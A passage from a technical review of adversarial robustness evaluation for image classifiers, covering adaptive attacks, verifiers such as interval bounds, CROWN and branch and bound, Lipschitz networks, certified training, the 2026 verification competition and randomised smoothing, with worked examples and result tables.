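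An adaptive attack can give a lower, and therefore tighter, upper bound, but its result is harder to compare across models because experts may have spent weeks attacking one and an afternoon attacking another. Designers also have little reason to break their own defence, and outside experts are scarce. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues counted about ten papers proposing defences for every one that re-examined them. Re-examination can also be slow. In the 2018 study, rebuilding the defences took five times as long as attacking them.

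Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have broken all 13 defences they studied. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) gives evidence against part of this conclusion. It splits earlier adaptive attacks into reusable parts and uses a program to search for the combination that works best against each defence. On ten of 24 defences, the program found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it did about as well or better. Adaptation can therefore be partly automated, at least when the right parts already exist. The study does not show whether the program could break a defence that requires a new idea.

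Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test, which seems right, and it also seems to be a good basis for comparing similar adversarially trained models. Researchers should also test a defense that uses a new mechanism against an attack designed for it before crediting it with a gain of a few percentage points.

Recent findings also suggest that weak attacks can overstate a model's robustness. Talluri's April 2026 review describes a 2025 study in which the TRADES variant of adversarial training masked gradients under certain training settings. Another 2025 study examined diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove both the noise and the perturbation. The defense's apparent robustness collapsed once the attackers computed the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. The review also cites an attack that beat AutoAttack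 on 16 of 20 defended models.

Other work tries to judge the quality of an evaluation directly. Talluri's software checks for gradient masking before running computationally intensive attacks, and he reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure does not include the cases it missed, which matter more to someone relying on a high robustness score. Talluri also describes a measure that predicts robustness from how well a network separates the classes internally. It is about 30 times faster than PGD and ranks models much as AutoAttack does, but its developers tested it only on convolutional networks. It also cannot prove that an image is vulnerable, as an attack can, because it produces no adversarial examples.

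AI systems may make tailored attacks much easier to produce. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could break image defences without human help. Their agent broke 75% of the defences written as exercises but only 13% of those taken from real research code. A stronger language model broke fewer of the exercises (54%) but more of the real defences (21%), so success on the exercises is a poor guide to success on real defences. The figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current systems can do.

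## Certified radii from bounds on the network

A new attack can lower a model's robust accuracy at any time, but a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction holds against every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Given a network, an image and a budget, it may prove the image robust, find an adversarial example or give up. The certified radius, c(x), is the largest budget for which it has a proof, and certified accuracy is

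C(ε) = (1/n) Σ 1[F(xᵢ) = yᵢ and c(xᵢ) ≥ ε].

True robust accuracy lies between this figure and the empirical one: C(ε) ≤ A(ε) ≤ Â(ε).

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if it never certifies an image that has an adversarial example within the budget. It is complete if, given enough time, it certifies every image that has none. A sound verifier can still be useless, since a program that never certifies any image is sound. Certifying every image would make a program complete but unsound.

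Fast verifiers are usually sound but incomplete. When one fails to certify an image, the image may be vulnerable, or the proof method may be too crude. For example, the loose proof for the linear classifier earlier could not certify an ℓ2 budget of 0.9, although the robust radius was 1. Complete verifiers also leave images undecided in practice, because testers have to set a time limit.

### Interval bounds

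The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces every number in the network with a range that must contain it. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, set out the steps. Each input value starts with a range that extends ε on either side of the original. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns ranges with centres c and half-widths r into ranges with

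c′ = Wc + b and r′ = |W|r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The next step in most networks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a range from l to u becomes max(0, l) to max(0, u). After the last layer, the verifier compares the lowest possible logit of the predicted class with the highest possible logit of every other class. If the first is still larger, no perturbation within the budget can change the answer. The whole computation costs about as much as running the network twice.

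For the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and input (1, 0.5), the score's range has centre 5 and half-width 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. Its lower end, 5 − 7ε, is positive for every budget ε below 5/7, so the certified radius is 5/7. This equals the true ℓ∞ robust radius because each input value enters the score only once.

Now take a network with one input and two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x). Its output is

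ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1,

and it returns the first class when the output is positive. The output is always 1, so the robust radius is infinite. At x = 1, with a budget of up to 1, each neuron's value ranges from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. Interval arithmetic subtracts the highest value of the second neuron from the lowest value of the first and gets a lower bound of (1 − ε) − (1 + ε) + 1 = 1 − 2ε. This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.5, so the method certifies nothing at or beyond that budget. The ranges carry no information about the two neurons always being equal, and the calculation allows for a case that cannot occur.

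Real networks have thousands of neurons that depend on the same pixels, and the error grows with every layer. Unless a deep network was trained for interval bounds, the final ranges are usually too wide to certify anything.

### Linear relaxation

A tighter method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input by bounding it between two linear functions instead of two numbers. If a neuron's input z is never negative within the budget, ReLU returns z and the bound is exact. In the network above, this holds for budgets up to 1. Both neurons then equal x, so they cancel and the lower bound is 1.

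For larger budgets, z can have either sign, and ReLU has a bend at zero. If z ranges from l to u, with l negative and u positive, two straight lines enclose it:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The best-known method of this kind, CROWN, works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with its lower line where the neuron's weight is positive and its upper line where the weight is negative, until only a linear function of the input remains. Minimizing that function over the budget is as easy as it is for the linear classifier.

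With a budget of 2, x ranges from −1 to 3 and the upper line is 0.75(x + 1). The output is therefore at least

αx − 0.75(x + 1) + 1 = (α − 0.75)x + 0.25.

The slope α is free. The proof fails with α = 1, because the bound falls to 0 at x = −1, but it succeeds with α = 0.75, because the terms in x cancel and leave a bound of 0.25. An extension of the method, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. In this example the best slopes certify every budget below 1 + √2, or about 2.41, which is nearly five times the limit from interval bounds.

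This method takes more computation and memory. The lines for each neuron depend on l and u, so the backward pass has to run again for every hidden layer, and the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the depth.

### Branch and bound

At a budget of 3, even the best slope gives a lower bound of −1/3. The bound is loose because ReLU bends at zero, so a verifier can split the problem there. Both neurons return x when x is zero or more, and both return 0 when x is zero or less. The output is 1 in each half, so the two cases together prove that it is exactly 1 at every budget.

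Branch and bound applies this idea repeatedly. The verifier first computes a lower bound for the whole problem. If that bound does not prove safety, the verifier picks a neuron whose input can have either sign, splits the problem in two by that sign, and bounds each part. It discards the parts it can prove safe and keeps splitting the others. Once a part has no such neurons left, the network is linear there and the verifier can solve that part exactly, which makes the method complete. But 30 undecided neurons can produce 2³⁰, or about a billion, parts. Good bounds let the verifier discard large groups of them early.

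No known method avoids this explosion in every case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so solutions are easy to check, but no known algorithm always finds them quickly.

A standard member of that class is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". A ReLU network can represent this problem with 1 for true and 0 for false. For the example clause, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. For each variable, ReLU(xᵢ) − 2ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. The sum of these terms over all clauses and variables is never negative on inputs from 0 to 1, and it is zero only at a choice of true and false values that satisfies every clause.

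If the network changes its answer when this sum reaches zero, an input with every value at 0.5 is robust at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 exactly when the clauses have no solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network could therefore solve every satisfiability problem quickly. Conversely, given a list of which neurons are on and off, one can quickly check whether an adversarial example exists in the part of the input space with that pattern.

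The theorem concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that four verifiers solved every problem in a set of 100 networks that encode random formulas of this kind, with up to 100 variables.

### Lipschitz bounds

Another way to get a certified radius is to limit how fast the network's output can change. A function is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by some distance moves the output by at most L times that distance. If the list of logits moves by at most L‖δ‖₂, the gap between two logits shrinks most when one falls and the other rises by L‖δ‖₂/√2 each. The gap therefore changes by at most √2 · L‖δ‖₂, and the prediction cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than

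(z_y − max zᵢ) / (√2 · L),

where y is the predicted class and the maximum is over the others. An image with logits 3, 1 and 0 has a margin of 2, so with L = 1 its certified ℓ2 radius is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies L by 100 as well and leaves the radius unchanged, so the trick that blinded cross-entropy attacks gains nothing here.

Once L is available, a certificate costs a single run of the network. The hard part is finding a small enough L. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out that nearly every standard network has a finite Lipschitz constant, with attention layers as the exception, and that multiplying the constants of the layers gives a cheap but very pessimistic estimate. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. The network with the two cancelling neurons shows the same weakness on a small scale. Its first layer copies x into two neurons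 and has a constant of √2, ReLU has a constant of 1, and the output weights (1, −1) have a constant of √2. The product is 2, which gives a certified radius of 1/2, the same as intervals, although the output never changes at all. (This network has a single score rather than two logits, so the extra √2 does not apply.)

Developers therefore build networks in which no layer can stretch distances, for example by using orthogonal matrices, which only rotate or reflect. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is then at most 1. These 1-Lipschitz networks are mostly used for ℓ2 budgets. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that they and randomised smoothing give the best results for such budgets. Cullen and colleagues write that Lipschitz certificates can be ten times faster to compute than those from smoothing,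 but work with fewer architectures and often give smaller radii.

Lipschitz networks have also reached the largest size of any method in this section. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained 1-Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters on ImageNet and improved certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz models by up to 8% at an ℓ2 budget of 1. This budget is small for a large image and guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only about 0.66/255.

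### Certified training

Most verifiers do badly on networks that weren't trained to be easy to verify, even robust ones. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) trained five networks adversarially and gave a complete verifier 1,000 seconds per image. It certified none of the first ten images for any of the networks. They put the certified accuracy at about zero, which is probably right, but ten images is a small sample. If a network's certified accuracy were 26%, the verifier would still certify none of ten random images about one time in 20.

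Certified training makes the network easier to bound. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst perturbation that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training minimises an upper bound, computed from the worst logits that the interval bounds allow. To reduce this upper bound, the network has to classify well and keep its intervals narrow. The loss would penalise a network like the one with two cancelling neurons but not one that simply returned 1, although both compute the same function.

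Intervals are the loosest bounds described above, yet they work best for training. Melis and colleagues cite earlier research that attributes this to the loss produced by tighter methods, which has more jumps and is harder to minimise. Developers can train with intervals and then use a much stronger verifier on the finished network.

Narrow intervals restrict what a network can learn, and clean accuracy suffers. On CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues' certified networks had 9.5 points lower clean accuracy than their adversarially trained counterparts at a budget of 2/255, and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. Recent methods reduce the loss by combining the two kinds of training. One of them, MTL-IBP, minimises

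α × interval loss + (1 − α) × adversarial loss.

Melis and colleagues' own method, AD-CERT, replaces the second term with one that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher on attacked images. In their tests on TinyImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes, the weight α ranged from 0.0005 to 0.05. Lowering α raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy, until α was so low that the network became too hard to certify.

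The table gives the highest certified accuracies that Melis et al. and Ladner et al. report, alongside the results of training on interval bounds alone. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Test set and ℓ∞ budget | Interval bounds alone | Highest certified accuracy | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54% / 93.80% | 98.85% / 93.98% | AD-CERT |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 83.54% / 66.04% | MTL-IBP |
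| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.84% / 40.39% | SortNet |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77% / 19.82% | 41.89% / 28.35% | MTL-IBP, wider network |

Progress has been much faster at small budgets. At 8/255, the best ReLU network in Melis and colleagues' comparison has a certified accuracy of 35.84%, barely half a percentage point above plain interval training. SortNet, a specialised 1-Lipschitz architecture, has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 but does far worse than the best methods in the other two difficult settings, with 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet.

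Kaulen and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about large budgets after tuning four training methods in the same way, with 300 trials per method and setting. They found that the older methods had looked worse than they were because earlier papers had tuned them poorly, and that researchers commonly choose training settings by their results on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate images instead, every method did worse on CIFAR-10. Published certified accuracies are therefore probably somewhat too high as predictions for new images, even though each certificate is valid.

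Complete verification of the trained networks is slow. For the MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, it took Kaulen and colleagues 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change which settings performed best.

Undecided images can also make two networks impossible to rank. Ladner and colleagues list two versions of the CIFAR-10 network trained for 2/255, with these results at a limit of 1,000 seconds:

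| Network | Certified | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.04% | 6.58% | 66.04% to 72.62% |
| Wider | 60.28% | 14.33% | 60.28% to 74.61% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wider network's, but the wider network may still be more robust. Its certified accuracy may be lower only because it is harder to verify.

### The 2026 verification competition

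VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. For the 2026 edition, the organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, which combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, solved 3,164 of them (94%). This share overstates the state of the art, because 1,080 of the problems involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters.

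α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. Cullen and colleagues had written in 2025 that interval and relaxation methods were infeasible for complex architectures or high-dimensional data, but this result shows that size alone no longer makes them infeasible. The result does not give a certified accuracy for ImageNet, because the competition did not test a representative set of pictures at a common perturbation budget. Some of the 18 properties allow changes to a single pixel and others to the whole image.

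Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. One benchmark has 60 problems from the six certified networks that Ladner and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. α,β-CROWN had previously failed to solve 18 of these problems in 1,000 seconds. The best tool, again α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60, proving 27 images robust and finding adversarial examples for the other 11.

The competition also tests soundness, since bugs and rounding errors can make a verifier issue false certificates. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a counterexample has to produce it. This catches a false proof only if some tool finds the counterexample, so the α,β-CROWN team contributed a benchmark with counterexamples that ordinary attacks are unlikely to find. On the benchmark's 60 problems, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN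 itself received one. Vibecheck, which came second overall, received none in the entire main track. Its two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

The results for vision transformers, networks built around attention layers, show why such tests matter. The competition's two transformers are tiny, with at most 76,000 parameters, and the budget was 1/255. α,β-CROWN certified 123 of 200 images, while the tool ACT, which finished tenth overall, certified all 200. ACT may have better bounds for attention, but it also received ten penalties on other benchmarks. This benchmark excluded images for which its designers had found adversarial examples, so a tool that automatically certified every image would also have had a perfect score. The organisers eventually want to require verifiers to output proofs that another program can check.

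## Certified radii from randomised smoothing

The verifiers in the previous section work through a network layer by layer, which gets harder as networks grow. Randomised smoothing instead treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, takes a vote among the network's predictions, and derives a certified ℓ2 radius from the size of the majority. Lécuyer and colleagues first used it as a provable defence, but the radius they proved was smaller than it could have been. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be certified from the vote alone.

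### The smoothed classifier

The original network is the base classifier, f. For an image x, let η be a list of random numbers, one per colour value, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f is most likely to return for x + η:

g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c).

Let p_A be the probability of this class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. Cohen and colleagues prove that g returns the same class under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

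R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). If σ = 0.5 and the base classifier returns the top class for 90% of noisy copies, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The theorem assumes nothing about the base classifier's architecture or size, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier. The base classifier may still have an adversarial example very close to x. A short perturbation can change one of its predictions but has little effect on the vote, because the noise is much longer than the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64.

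### Proof for two classes

Suppose f returns class A for noisy copies of x with probability p_A, which is above one half, and an attacker shifts the image by δ. The proof must show that f still returns A with probability above one half for noisy copies of x + δ. Since the proof can use only p_A, it must cover the worst case, which is the base classifier that returns A with the lowest probability around x + δ among all those that return A with probability p_A around x.

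This worst classifier should return A at points that are likely as noisy copies of x but unlikely as noisy copies of x + δ. For a point z, the second probability density divided by the first is

exp((2δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖₂²) / 2σ²).

The ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier returns A at the points with the lowest ratios, including just enough of them for their total probability around x to equal p_A. These points form a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. Any other region with probability p_A around x would replace some of them with points that have higher ratios, which would raise A's probability around x + δ. Statisticians call this argument the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

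Let t be the distance from x to the boundary. Along the direction of δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the half-space has probability Φ(t/σ) around x. Setting this equal to p_A gives t = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). The perturbation moves the centre of the noise ‖δ‖₂ closer to the boundary, so A's share falls to

Φ((t − ‖δ‖₂)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

This is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which proves the formula. In the example with a radius of 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.4 can lower A's share from 90% to no lower than 68.5%. With more than two classes, the same argument also limits how fast the runner-up's share can grow, and R is the smallest distance at which the two shares can be equal.

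### When the radius is exact

The theorem is tight, unlike the earlier bounds, in the sense that R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. For any longer perturbation, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed prediction changes.

The linear classifier used throughout, with a score of 5 and ‖w‖₂ = 5, is one of these worst cases. Adding noise changes the score by a normal amount with standard deviation ‖w‖₂σ = 5σ, so the score stays positive with probability p_A = Φ(5/5σ) = Φ(1/σ). The certified radius is

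R = σΦ⁻¹(Φ(1/σ)) = σ × 1/σ = 1,

which is the true robust radius, whatever the value of σ. Smoothing also leaves a two-class linear classifier's predictions unchanged, because the noise always falls more often on the side of the boundary where the input lies.

For other base classifiers, the certified radius may be far smaller than the true robust radius. Suppose a network's errors lie in tiny regions scattered so evenly that it misclassifies 10% of the noisy copies of any image. The smoothed classifier's prediction then never changes, and its robust radius is infinite. But p_A is 0.9, so the certified radius is only 1.28σ.

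### Sampling and abstention

For a neural network, p_A has no formula, so testers have to estimate it. Cohen and colleagues' algorithm first classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most common class as its guess for A. It then counts the votes for that class among 100,000 new copies, which are needed because the class may have won the first vote partly by luck. From this count it computes a lower confidence bound on p_A. This bound exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α, which Cohen and colleagues set to 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the algorithm returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise it abstains, and the image counts as an error in the certified accuracy.

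Suppose σ = 0.5 and 90% of the noisy copies are classified as A. With 100 copies, the lower bound on the probability of A is about 0.775 and the certified radius is 0.38. With 100,000 copies, the bound is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63, close to the 0.64 that an exact probability of 0.9 would give.

Even a unanimous vote certifies only a limited radius. If all n copies vote for A, the lower bound is α^(1/n), because a smaller p_A would produce n matching votes with a probability below α. The largest possible radius for α = 0.001 is therefore σΦ⁻¹(0.001^(1/n)):

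| Noisy copies | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.3σ |

The certified radius therefore depends on the number of samples as well as on the model. For the linear classifier with σ = 0.1, the formula gives a radius of 1, but the radius certified from 100,000 samples is at most 0.38.

The algorithm assumes that all the remaining probability belongs to one rival class instead of estimating p_B. This can greatly understate the radius. If p_A is 0.45 and the runner-up has 0.2, the full formula gives a radius of 0.36σ, but the algorithm abstains because p_A is below one half. Using the full formula requires confidence bounds that hold for every class at once. The simplest way to get them is to divide α by the number of classes, which makes each bound looser. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*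 (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) groups the unlikely classes together, which typically reduces the number of bounds needed on ImageNet from 1,000 to between three and five. It also reports that some earlier papers divided α by too small a number, which made their certificates less reliable than stated.

Predicting without certifying takes far fewer samples. The prediction algorithm returns the top class if its lead over the runner-up is too large to be chance, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can cause abstentions. In the example with radius 0.64, a perturbation of length 0.6 can lower A's share to 53%, and 100 votes are too few to distinguish that from a tie. The certificate rules out a change in the smoothed classifier's answer, but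 the sampled version may still abstain.

### The choice of noise level

A smoothed classifier is only useful if its base classifier can recognise noisy images. Ordinary networks cannot do this, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images. In *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021) smoothed an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25, and accuracy fell to 0% on at least eight of the ten classes. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet after training on noisy images, as reported in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025).

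| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 66.7% | 49.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57.2% | 45.8% | 37.2% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 32.6% | 19.4% | 12.2% |

The best figure at each radius matches the results Cohen and colleagues published in 2019, which were 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 19% at 2.0. (Their paper lists σ = 0.5 for the last of these, which must be a misprint, since 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 1.9 at that noise level.) No other certified defence worked on full-size ImageNet images at the time. The 2019 figures come from 500 test images, so the 49% has a margin of error of about 4.4 points. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time. An ImageNet image took 110 seconds, so certifying all 50,000 validation images would have taken over 1,500 hours.

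More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. The table contains zeros because sampling cannot certify a radius above 3.8σ, which is 0.95 for σ = 0.25. Mohapatra and colleagues measured this trade-off at much higher noise levels on CIFAR-10. Their average radius covers all images and counts a misclassified image as zero.

| σ | Average radius, all images | Average radius, correct images | Accuracy in the worst class | Accuracy in the best class |
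|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 67.8% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.80 | 42.4% | 81.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.07 | 20.8% | 72.8% |
| 3.0 | 0.32 | 1.80 | 1.2% | 41.0% |

As σ increases, the radius keeps growing for the images that the model still classifies correctly, but there are fewer of these images, and a larger share of them come from the easier classes. At σ = 1.0, the model correctly classified 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

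Mohapatra and colleagues explain this by showing that smoothing shrinks classes whose region is bounded. For example, suppose one class covers the numbers from −1 to 1 and a second class covers all the others. At 0, noise with σ = 1 stays inside the first region 68% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts the first class. With σ = 2, it stays inside only 38% of the time, so the smoothed classifier predicts the second class even at the centre of the first, and never predicts the first class anywhere. Training on noisy images doesn't necessarily prevent this.

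### Better base classifiers

The theorem works for any base classifier, so most of the progress since 2019 has come from improving that classifier. To get a large radius, it must classify nearly every noisy copy of the input correctly. Salman and colleagues (2019) added adversarial training, in which they searched for perturbations that fool the smoothed classifier and trained the base classifier on noisy copies of the perturbed images.

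Another approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, which then labels the cleaned image. The two together count as the base classifier. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model, a type of image generator that learns to remove noise, as the denoiser, so neither part needed training for robustness. DensePure, from the same year, also uses a diffusion model. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both. These appear below, with the results that Sun and colleagues report for the first two methods.

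| Base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on noisy images | 49.4% | 37.2% | 19.4% |
| Adversarially trained | 55.5% | 43.3% | 26.9% |
| Diffusion denoiser and classifier | not listed | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| DensePure | not listed | 67.0% | 42.2% |

At a radius of 1.0, certified accuracy has risen by about 30 points since 2019. But the two diffusion methods are slow because the denoiser has to process every noisy copy. Emmanouilidis and colleagues measured about 26 minutes per image for the first and 36 for DensePure, compared with 3 for ordinary smoothing. Their faster method reaches 45.7% at a radius of 1.0, but it relies on an estimated Lipschitz constant, so its radii are not proved.

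Among the 2025 smoothing methods in these comparisons, UCAN has the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0, at 50.1%. It uses asymmetric noise, which is stronger in some directions than in others and so certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball. UCAN's radius is comparable with the others only if it is measured along the ellipsoid's shortest axis. DensePure's 67.0% remains the highest certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 in the 2026 comparisons.

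### Faster certification

The safest way to save time is to take fewer samples. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, argue that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number is enough, with little loss. That may be true for typical images but not for the largest radii, since 1,000 samples can certify at most 2.5σ, compared with 3.8σ for the usual number. Another option is to sample until the result is clear, using confidence bounds that stay valid whenever sampling stops. In one comparison, such a method cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds, with 45.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 45.4% for ordinary sampling.

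Seferis and colleagues need to limit the number of samples because they apply smoothing to models that take an image and a text prompt and write an answer, which is slow to generate. They add noise to the image, keep the prompt fixed, and use a second model to sort the answers into two classes, harmful and harmless. They prove that the certificate holds for the true labels even if the second model makes mistakes, as long as it mislabels fewer than half the answers. The proof assumes that the second model is equally likely to mislabel harmful and harmless answers. If it sometimes labelled harmful answers as harmless but never the reverse, the share of harmless answers would be overestimated and the radius could be too large.

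*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sampling with a second network, which predicts the top class's share of the votes, q_A, from a single pass over the unaltered image. To correct for the network's errors, Park and colleagues run ordinary sampling on a set of calibration images, record how far each prediction exceeds the sampled lower bound, and choose an offset large enough to cover most of these gaps. The radius for a new image is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − offset).

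On four datasets, the share of images certified by the surrogate was at most 0.84 percentage points lower than with sampling using 10,000 copies. On CIFAR-10, for example, the surrogate correctly classified and certified 70.26% of images at some positive radius, compared with 70.88% for sampling. Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so it uses less computation overall than sampling only after about 50,000 to 100,000 images, or about 200,000 when compared with methods that already stop sampling early.

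Ordinary smoothing limits the chance of a false certificate to α for each image, however unusual, because only the noise is random. RRISE's guarantee is an average over images that resemble the calibration set, so the surrogate can be wrong about a particular image every time it is run. Park and colleagues' main results allow a failure rate of 25% for both RRISE and the sampling methods, instead of the usual 0.1%, though they also test stricter levels down to 1%.

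This difference matters most under attack. An image altered by an attacker may not resemble the calibration images, so the average guarantee doesn't cover it. The certificate also applies to the smoothed classifier, while the deployed system returns the surrogate's prediction. The surrogate is an ordinary network, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that its prediction will stay the same under a small perturbation. An operator could use RRISE to estimate radii for ordinary images, but should return to sampling when an attack is possible.

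Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, also avoid running the network on noisy copies of the image. They approximate most of the network by a linear function around the image, use it to estimate how noise would spread the logits, and convert that estimate into a distribution over class probabilities. Sampling from this distribution takes little compute. Certification took 10.8 seconds per ImageNet image, compared with 123.5 seconds for ordinary smoothing, and was up to 494 times faster on a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer.

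Lin and colleagues report that their method certifies 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0 without training the network on noisy images, but the same table gives good reason to doubt these certificates. For a network trained without noise, the correct class received more than half the votes on only 8.4% of images under ordinary sampling, while the new method put its share above half on 85.4%. If both figures refer to the same network, as the descriptions suggest, the estimated lower bound on p_A is too high for at least 77% of the images.

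The likely cause is the linear approximation, which holds for small changes, while noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 28 on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues' main theorem bounds only the error of the later conversion step. The certificates might still be valid for a different classifier that returns the approximation's top class. But the smoothing theorem requires a single base classifier for all inputs, and this method builds a new approximation for each image. Its certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with those from sampling.

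### High-dimensional images

Gaussian smoothing certifies ℓ2 radii, which are divided by √d to convert them to ℓ∞ radii, where d is the number of values in the image. *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that certified ℓ2 radii are similar on small and large images, so the ℓ∞ radius shrinks as images grow. The paper cites 2020 proofs by Yang and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues that this is a basic limit of smoothing, and that other kinds of noise cannot remove it as long as the certificate uses only the class probabilities.

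On ImageNet, certifying an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 samples, σ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to full brightness, and no picture would be recognisable under that much noise. On CIFAR-10, the required radius is 1.74, which is achievable. However, the highest certified accuracy Sun and colleagues report at a radius of 1.75 is 23.1%, well below the 40.39% that SortNet, the specialised architecture in the previous section, reaches at 8/255.

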